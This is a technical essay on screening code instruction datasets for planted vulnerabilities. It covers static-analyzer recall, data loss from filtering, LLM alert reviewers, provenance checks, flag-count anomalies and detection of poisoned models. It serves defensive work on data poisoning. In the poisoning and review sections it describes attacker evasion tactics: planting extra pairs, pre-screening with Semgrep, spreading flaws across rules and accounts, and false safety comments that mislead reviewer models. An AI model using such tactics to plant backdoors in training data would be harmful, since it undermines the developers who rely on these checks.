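The model solved only 39% of HumanEval problems before fine-tuning, so the benchmark could show that fine-tuning helped. In a larger test, each copy wrote 551,641 functions from their descriptions. Both reproduced the original code exactly about 11% of the time. Semgrep flagged 2.16% of the functions from the copy fine-tuned on filtered data, compared with 5.85% from the other copy.

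This is good evidence that deleting 6% of a very large dataset does little harm to average ability. But it comes from one small model and one language, and more than four million functions remained after the filtering.

In a newer experiment with a model about six times as large, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of Llama-3.1-8B on Python code from the second version of The Stack (*Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*). They removed the 9.7% of samples with invalid syntax, then 34.3% of the rest, mostly for low Pylint scores. The two steps discarded about 41% of the original samples, yet the Pylint step raised the HumanEval score by more than one point.

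That result doesn't show that a builder can safely delete 41% of an instruction dataset. Fujii and colleagues kept the amount of training text fixed, and no model finished a full pass through its dataset, so a smaller dataset did not mean less training. But a builder who makes the same number of passes over 95,000 pairs instead of 100,000 trains the model less. Pylint also checks mainly for style problems and errors, so it flags different code than a security scanner does.

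*daVinci-LLM* (2026) reports modest gains from a filter that uses a language model to score code quality. The filter removed material such as auto-generated files and configuration files full of fixed data. After training on 500 billion tokens, the improvement on HumanEval was minimal.

Filtering can also make a model worse. He and colleagues' review of data quality describes CleanTest, a filter for datasets of Java unit tests. It cut fine-tuning time by 25% on one dataset and 10% on another, and most results improved. But in one case, StarCoder's rate of producing tests that compile fell by 10.61%. In another experiment covered by the review, a model trained on 30% to 40% of an instruction dataset did slightly better than one trained on the full set. That experiment favoured good and varied samples, which a vulnerability scanner does not do.

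None of these larger experiments deleted code because of security flags. The closest evidence is a commercial claim in *Announcing SonarSweep* by Shaukat, the chief executive of Sonar, which makes SonarQube. He describes a service Sonar sells that repairs flaws in training data and filters out low-quality code. In tests that included Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, he reports up to 67% fewer vulnerabilities in the models' code with no loss of functional correctness. He doesn't say how much data the service deleted, and because it also repairs code, we can't tell from his result what effect deletion alone would have.

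### Why the average hides the loss

Flags are concentrated in a few kinds of task. After unsafe deserialization and SQL injection, the most common security findings in The Stack were running text as Python code, passing unsafe text to the operating system, and using weak cryptography. Semgrep's other rules often flagged web requests without a timeout and calls to outside programs whose results the code never checked. Deleting all flagged code therefore removes far more code that loads data, runs commands or uses the network than code that sorts lists.

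In the earlier estimate for the worked dataset, deleting every pair that Semgrep flags removes 5% of all clean pairs but 41% of those that involve security. The losses include 1,915 secure solutions to security tasks, almost a third of the total, which leaves the model fewer examples of how to do these tasks safely. The vulnerable share of the remaining security pairs falls only from 40% to 31%.

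The loss can be much worse. In Lunghi and colleagues' test on RiskyPy, the analyzers flagged 99 of the 115 secure programs that DeepSeek wrote, so a filter would have left only 16. RiskyPy is an extreme case because Lunghi and colleagues chose its tasks partly because they attract flags.

Standard tests would barely detect such a loss. If 5% of the 551,641 test functions resembled the deleted ones, and the filtered model could no longer reproduce any of that 5%, its overall exact-match rate would fall only from 11% to about 10.5%. HumanEval consists mostly of short exercises with strings, lists and numbers, so it measures even less of a model's ability to write database or encryption code.

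Experiments with ordinary text show that filtering can sharply reduce a model's knowledge of one subject without lowering its scores on others. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) deleted 8.42% of the documents from a pretraining set to keep models from learning about dangerous biology. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models knew much less about that subject, but their general abilities were unaffected. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out medical content. Their largest filtered models scored around chance on medical exams and showed no noticeable decline in other subjects.

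In both cases, the researchers tried to remove all the data on a subject so that the model would not know it. A vulnerability scan leaves many secure examples in place, so the effect on a code model should be weaker. The size of the difference is unknown because Improta and colleagues did not report the models' success rate separately for security-related tasks.

Some evidence suggests that a model needs secure examples for each weakness. When He, Vero and colleagues added their security examples to ordinary instruction data, the share of secure programs rose by 21 to 30 percentage points on the weaknesses those examples covered. On weaknesses they did not cover, the results for four models changed by −4, −0.5, +1 and +10 points. If a filter removes most of the secure examples for one weakness, examples for others may not make up for them.

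Similarly, when Wang and colleagues trained models to reason about security, models trained on standalone puzzles unrelated to security wrote code that worked less often and was less secure than code from models trained on security-related tasks. The puzzles also lacked the libraries that real programs use, which may explain part of the difference.

Before training, a builder can check for this kind of loss by counting deletions for each topic, such as database queries or encryption, and by counting secure and insecure solutions separately where possible. A filter can discard only 5% of the whole dataset and still remove half the examples of how to run a system command.

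### Poison left after filtering

If an attacker plants *P* pairs and the filter has recall *r*, the number left is:

poison left = *P* × (1 − *r*)

Semgrep's 58% recall leaves 104 of the 250 poisoned pairs in the worked dataset. Whether the deletions prevented anything depends on how many pairs the attack needs. If the attack succeeds above some fixed number and fails below it, there are three possible outcomes.

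| Poisoned pairs the attack needs | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 104 or fewer | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 105 to 250 | Succeeds | Fails |
| More than 250 | Fails | Fails |

The filter changes the outcome only in the middle row, and the number of poisoned examples needed for triggerless vulnerable code is unknown. In practice, the attack's success rate probably falls gradually as the filter removes poisoned examples, so filtering might weaken an attack without stopping it.

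An attacker can also compensate for the filter by planting more pairs. If the scan misses 42%, the attacker needs to plant about 600 to leave 250 in the dataset. This is more work, but still feasible where one person can submit hundreds of solutions. An attacker who screens the solutions with Semgrep beforehand still needs to plant only 250.

### When the deletions are worth it

Some builders will think the protection is worth losing 5% of the data, even if nearly every flag is a false positive. The evidence on average ability supports them, and a smaller dataset also costs slightly less to train on. Removing 146 of 250 poisoned pairs could stop some attacks, and the builder doesn't need to know in advance whether there was an attack.

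The opposing view is that filtering rarely prevents an attack. Suppose that 1% of datasets contain such an attack, as guessed earlier, and that one attack in three needs a number of pairs in the middle row of the table. The filter would then stop an attack that would otherwise succeed in about one dataset in 300. In the other 299, the builder would discard thousands of innocent pairs, along with many secure examples, without preventing an attack. Both rates are guesses, but the share of datasets that benefit stays small unless attacks are much more common than the lack of confirmed cases suggests.

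Dataset size can help settle the disagreement. Deleting 5% of OpenCodeInstruct would remove 250,000 samples and leave 4.75 million, probably including plenty on every common task. The full security dataset that He, Vero and colleagues used had 1,268 samples covering 25 weaknesses in six languages. Some combinations of weakness and language had so few examples that the researchers duplicated examples until each combination had at least 20, which made the trained model more secure and its results more consistent. Losing even ten samples from a dataset this small could matter.

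Their results also suggest that just over a thousand samples can raise the secure share by more than 20 points, so a builder who has deleted 1,915 secure solutions may not need to replace them all. The replacements do have to cover the weaknesses that lost the most examples to the filter.

Discarded pairs are easy to replace if a model can write new solutions and an analyzer can screen them, as with Li and colleagues' 15,600 programs, but hard to replace if experts wrote the originals. Manually reviewing flagged pairs to recover the clean ones is slow. A code audit cited by He and colleagues took about 108 person-hours for 333 samples, or roughly 20 minutes each. At that pace, checking 5,000 flagged pairs would take about 1,600 hours.

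Repairing flagged code avoids some of the loss. *Clean Code, Better Models* (2025) presents a tool that removed 91.6% of the code smells (signs of poor design or style) that SonarQube found in Python functions from CodeSearchNet. Fujii and colleagues had a model rewrite the code that passed their filters. Rewriting for style raised scores on HumanEval and a stricter version of it by 7 to 9 points, and a second rewrite to make each sample self-contained and more efficient added another 5 to 6. Filtering had raised scores far less. Neither project targeted vulnerabilities, and rewriting carries risks. According to He and colleagues, automatic renaming in Fujii and colleagues' pipeline lowered the score on MBPP, another Python benchmark, by about 10 points.

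Developers may also be able to keep a flagged pair and exclude only the flagged line from training. Rathi and Radford did this with text, excluding individual medical words instead of deleting whole documents. For the same reduction in medical knowledge, their models kept more of their knowledge of biology, a related subject. The largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, and no one appears to have tried this on lines of code that a vulnerability scanner flags.

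Correctly identified insecure code can be useful for training. He, Vero and colleagues trained their models to imitate the secure version of each program and avoid the insecure one. When they left out the insecure versions, the share of generated programs that were secure fell from 92% to 87% for one model and from 91% to 79% for another. This method requires a secure counterpart for each insecure program, and false positives would teach the model to avoid safe code.

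If the worked dataset has a 1% chance of containing the 250 planted pairs, deleting every pair that Semgrep flags removes about 1.5 poisoned pairs on average. Under the same estimates, it also removes 2,155 accidental vulnerabilities and 2,813 secure pairs. For a large general dataset, removing accidental vulnerabilities is a much better reason to accept the loss of secure pairs than the chance of catching an attacker.

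## Staged screening and comparison with expected rates

In the worked dataset, a Semgrep flag raises a pair's chance of being poison to only 2%. A screener can get stronger evidence by testing the flagged pairs again, checking who supplied them, comparing the number of flags with the number in trusted data, or examining the model trained on the dataset.

### A second test on the flagged pairs

A flag from a second test multiplies the odds again. The odds that a pair flagged by Semgrep is poisoned are 1 to 48. A second test that flags 80% of poisoned pairs and 8% of innocent ones has a likelihood ratio of 10, so its flag raises the odds to 10 to 48, a precision of 17%. It would keep 117 of the 146 poisoned pairs that Semgrep flagged and 560 of the 7,000 innocent ones. The screener would have 677 pairs to read instead of 7,146, but one test or the other would have missed 133 of the 250 poisoned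 pairs.

The multiplication is valid only if the second test works as well on flagged pairs as on the rest. A second copy of Semgrep would flag the same 7,146 pairs and add no information. We can check this condition for two different analyzers with figures from Firouzi and Ghafari, whose target was vulnerable code. Semgrep's precision was 52%, and CodeQL's likelihood ratio was about 3.1. If their errors were independent, precision on samples flagged by both tools would be about 77%. It was actually 76%, but the errors were not independent. The tools agreed more often than chance on both vulnerable and secure samples, and the two effects on precision nearly cancelled out.

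Other tools' false positives may overlap more. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) ran four analyzers on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of small Java programs. At least 710 of the 1,325 safe programs were flagged by all three of CodeQL, Semgrep and SonarQube. If the tools' errors had been independent, the expected number would be about 640.

### Language models as reviewers of alerts

Several teams have used a language model as the second test, asking it whether an analyzer's alert is correct. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, tried this on 433 alerts from Tencent. The alerts were for ordinary bugs such as division by zero, and 328 of them were false. With a basic prompt, four models could barely separate real bugs from false alarms. The same models did far better in LLM4PFA, a system that uses static analysis to work out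 which conditions must hold for the program to reach the suspected bug.

In *VulnSAGE*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that gathers the code relevant to an alert and makes the model cite the program relations behind its verdict. A separate program then checks those relations. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes a simpler system in which a model reviews Semgrep's findings with the surrounding code. Xiong and Zhang used agents, which can open files and run commands before deciding.

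The likelihood ratios in the table follow from the published results.

| Reviewer and alerts | Real findings kept | False alarms kept | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt, Tencent alerts, Du and colleagues | 62% to 84% | 48% to 74% | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| LLM4PFA, Tencent alerts, Du and colleagues | 75% to 88% | 2% to 6% | 15 to 40 |
| VulnSAGE, C and C++ alerts, Chen and colleagues | 94% | 8% | 11 |
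| Semgrep alerts, *QASecClaw* | About 97% | 11% | About 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 agent, OWASP Benchmark, Xiong and Zhang | 78% | 6% | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 agent, recent C and C++ projects, Xiong and Zhang | 96% | 5% | 21 |
| GPT-5 agent, real Java projects, Xiong and Zhang | 33% | 7% | 5 |

A ratio of 10 is therefore realistic for telling real vulnerabilities from false alarms. But a reviewer that removes nearly all false alarms may also remove many real vulnerabilities. The GPT-5 agent in the last row dismissed 93% of the false alarms and two thirds of the real vulnerabilities, in a sample of only 50 alerts. The share of real vulnerabilities lost also depends on the type of weakness. On the OWASP Benchmark, the Claude agent dismissed 1% of real SQL injection findings, but 77% of those for weak cryptography and 85% of those for weak hashing. *ZeroFalse* reports that smaller models lose more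 real findings than the largest ones.

Most of the good results also depended on code outside the flagged line. When Xiong and Zhang stopped the Claude agent from opening other files in the C and C++ projects, its accuracy fell from 96% to 44%, because it often could not reach a verdict. An instruction pair has no other files to open, so the reviewer should judge only whether the code would be unsafe with untrusted input.

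The reviewer can still read the task. Pallakonda and colleagues tested something similar on commands issued by software agents. A small classifier flagged dangerous-looking commands, and a language model then read the conversation to decide whether the user's request justified them. The second step cut the false positive rate from 16.35% to 1.73% without missing any malicious commands. All the malicious commands carried the same payload, so the test doesn't show how well the method would detect different ones.

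#### What the reviewer cannot separate

All these reviewers look for real flaws, not planted ones. In the earlier estimate for a general dataset, Semgrep flagged 4,968 innocent pairs and 135 poisoned ones. The next table applies VulnSAGE's rates to all of these pairs, which is generous given the missing context.

| Pairs | Flagged by Semgrep | Kept after review |
|---|---|---|
| Poison, vulnerable | 135 | 128 |
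| Innocent, vulnerable | 2,155 | 2,035 |
| Innocent, secure | 2,813 | 232 |
| Total | 5,103 | 2,395 |

The review raises precision for vulnerable code from 45% to 90%. It also doubles precision for poison, but only from 2.6% to 5.3%, just below the 5.9% ceiling for a perfect scanner. The likelihood ratio for poison is about 2 instead of 11 because the reviewer correctly keeps the accidental vulnerabilities. Reaching 17% would require a second test that detects a difference between planted and accidental vulnerabilities.

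The review is well worth its cost for a builder who wants to remove all vulnerable code. Du and colleagues measured a cost of $0.0011 to $0.12 per alert, so reviewing all 5,103 flags would cost about $6 to $610. Tencent's developers needed 10 to 20 minutes per alert.

An attacker who writes the samples can also try to mislead the reviewer. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested language models on C and C++ functions accompanied by notes from an analyzer, some of them false. False assurances that a missing safety check was present lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. This is mildly reassuring for reviewing alerts, but a planted solution can include its own false assurance, such as a comment that the input has already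 been validated.

Liu and Gao describe earlier work, ALIBI, in which false safety claims in comments hid vulnerabilities from language models. Separating the code from such comments worked better than telling the model to distrust them. A screener can therefore strip comments before review. Liu and Gao also had a model check each of the analyzer's claims in a separate step, which recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model. The gain for a second model was about half as large and not statistically significant.

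### Screening by source

A screener can use evidence about who supplied a pair to distinguish two pieces of identical code. Suppose that newly created accounts supplied 5,000 pairs in the worked dataset, including 200 of the 250 poisoned ones. The base rate among these pairs is 4%, 16 times the overall rate. At the rates from Improta's test, Semgrep would flag 117 of the poisoned pairs and 337 of the innocent ones, for a precision of 26%. Precision among the other 95,000 pairs would be 0.4%, so the screener should read the flags from new accounts first.

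This gain depends entirely on the assumption that new accounts supplied most of the poison. If the poison were spread evenly across all accounts, dividing the data by account age would not change the base rate.

A builder with no particular suspicion can compare flag rates between contributors. If one account supplied 1,000 pairs, including all 250 poisoned ones, Semgrep would flag about 199 of them, compared with 70 for an ordinary contributor. But it might flag about 220 of 1,000 pairs from an innocent contributor who specialises in security, based on the 22% rate for secure solutions to the targeted tasks. The builder should therefore compare contributors on similar tasks. An attacker can also defeat the comparison by submitting one poisoned pair from each of 250 accounts.

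For any of this, the builder needs a record for every pair:

- the page or repository it came from, with the exact version
- the account that uploaded it, when that account was created, and when the upload happened
- for synthetic pairs, the seed, the teacher model and the prompt
- any later edits, and the sources of duplicates that the builder removed

The uploading account matters because the author named in a commit may be false, as in the malware campaign that kept the original authors' names. The builder should save these details during collection, since accounts and pages may disappear. No one appears to have measured how much screening by source improves the precision of poison detection in code instruction data.

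### Comparing flag counts with a trusted set

A builder can also check whether the dataset has more flags than expected by comparing it with a trusted reference set. The reference set needs to have a similar mix of tasks and be scanned with the same analyzer, version and rules.

At a false positive rate *f*, the number of flags in *n* clean pairs varies by chance with a standard deviation of:

standard deviation = √[*n* × *f* × (1 − *f*)]

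At the 7% rate from Improta's test, 100,000 clean pairs produce about 7,018 flags, with a standard deviation of 81. The 250 poisoned pairs in the worked dataset produce 146 flags, while the clean pairs they replace would have produced about 18. The excess is 128 flags, or 1.6 standard deviations. About one clean dataset in 18 would show an excess at least that large by chance.

The excess is much clearer if all the flagged poison falls under one rule. Suppose that rule normally fires 50 times, with a standard deviation of about 7, and now fires 196 times. The excess is about 20 standard deviations. A builder who checks hundreds of rules should set a high threshold, because some rules will show a large excess by chance. Among the 686 rules in Improta and colleagues' scan, about one would exceed three standard deviations this way. At a threshold of four, 28 extra flags would be enough to flag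 the rule as unusual. At Semgrep's recall, about 48 planted pairs would produce that many flags.

However, these calculations assume that the reference set gives the exact expected count. The share of C and C++ snippets that Cppcheck flagged fell by about 5% between the 2018 and 2022 data, even with the same version of the tool. A shift of that size in the dataset in the worked example would change the total by about 350 flags, nearly three times the effect of the poison. The total count is therefore almost useless for finding an attack this small.

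Counts for a single rule can shift much more. Code injection matches per code block rose more than fivefold between the two versions of the Python archive that Jallow and Bugiel compared, which is more than the fourfold rise in the example. A teacher model that repeats one mistake could have the same effect.

An unexpected excess is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove an attack. It narrows the search considerably, since 146 of the 196 pairs flagged under the rule in the example are poisoned, a precision of 74%. The builder could check whether the flagged pairs share a source, or delete all of them and lose only 50 unpoisoned pairs.

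An attacker can hide the excess by spreading the flaws over many rules. Twenty rules that each normally fire 50 times would gain about seven flags each, roughly one standard deviation. But the model would then be trained on fewer examples of each flaw, which could weaken the attack.

### Testing the trained model

Instead of judging samples, a builder can fine-tune a model on the dataset and check whether it has learned a planted flaw. CodeScan, the scanner that Yan and colleagues introduced in March 2026, does this without access to the training data or any trigger. It relies on the tendency of a poisoned model to complete the planted code once it has the first token. For each weakness that the user wants to check, CodeScan works as follows:

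1. Take 20 unfinished programs that a clean model would normally complete securely.
2. Add one candidate token to the end of each and let the model continue.
3. Compare the structure of the 20 continuations, ignoring differences in names and values.
4. If many share a structure, ask a language model whether it contains the weakness.
5. If it does, report the model as poisoned. Otherwise, try the next token.

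The screening compares the structure of code samples because a model may write the same planted flaw with different variable names each time. It also checks repeated code for a weakness, because clean models repeat themselves too, for example when listing the months of the year.

Yan and colleagues tested models with about 7 billion parameters, poisoned with and without triggers. CodeScan recovered the planted code from 81 of the 84 poisoned models and wrongly flagged 2 of the 27 clean ones, or 7.4%. They also tested one model and one weakness at lower poisoning rates, starting at 0.175% (140 of 80,000 samples) for triggerless poison. No rate produced a reliable attack that escaped detection, but in that test they gave CodeScan the correct first token instead of making it search for it.

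#### Why the unit of counting matters

CodeScan's results imply a likelihood ratio of about 13, not much higher than Semgrep's 8.3. But CodeScan's base rate is the share of datasets that contain poison, while Semgrep's is the share of pairs that are poison. Under the earlier guess, these are 1 in 100 and 1 in 40,000. A flag from CodeScan therefore raises the chance that the dataset is poisoned to about 12%, while a flag from Semgrep raises the chance that a pair is poisoned to only 1 in 4,800. Semgrep also has 100,000 chances to raise a false alarm on a clean dataset of 100,000 pairs, whereas CodeScan has one for each weakness it checks in the model.

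The 12% false positive rate is very uncertain because it comes from only 27 clean models. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%, which would put the precision between about 50% and 4%.

Checking for more weaknesses also produces more false alarms. Yan and colleagues wrongly flagged none of nine clean models for cross-site scripting, one of nine for disabled certificate checks, and one of nine for network sockets open to every interface. If these errors are independent, checking each model for all three weaknesses would wrongly flag about 21% of clean models, and precision would fall to about 4%. A builder who doesn't know what an attacker would plant has to check for many weaknesses or risk missing the planted one.

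#### Innocent flaws in clean models

Benign insecure code causes false positives here too. Clean models often wrote `s.bind("", 0)`, a pattern common in tutorials. It opens a network socket on every interface and so matches one of the weaknesses in the test. Yan and colleagues told the language model to ignore it because it was not the code they had planted. A builder scanning for an unknown attack would not know which insecure patterns to exclude.

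Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model could filter out some of these habits. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) uses this comparison to find triggerless poison in ordinary text. It finds the tasks on which the two models differ most, then looks for a phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and none of the base model's. The method worked in a range of settings on 216 poisoned models, with few false positives on clean ones.

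Sun and colleagues did not test code, and their rule would have to change to work on it. A base model probably already builds some SQL queries from strings, so the method would discard that pattern even if an attacker had made it far more common. Comparing how often the base and fine-tuned models write the flaw would avoid this problem, but unintentional mistakes in the fine-tuning data could also raise the rate.

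Flagging a model doesn't identify the poisoned pairs, but the code that CodeScan recovers shows what to look for. If it recovers a query built from strings, the builder can search the dataset again for SQL injection alone, for which the maximum precision calculated earlier was 45%.
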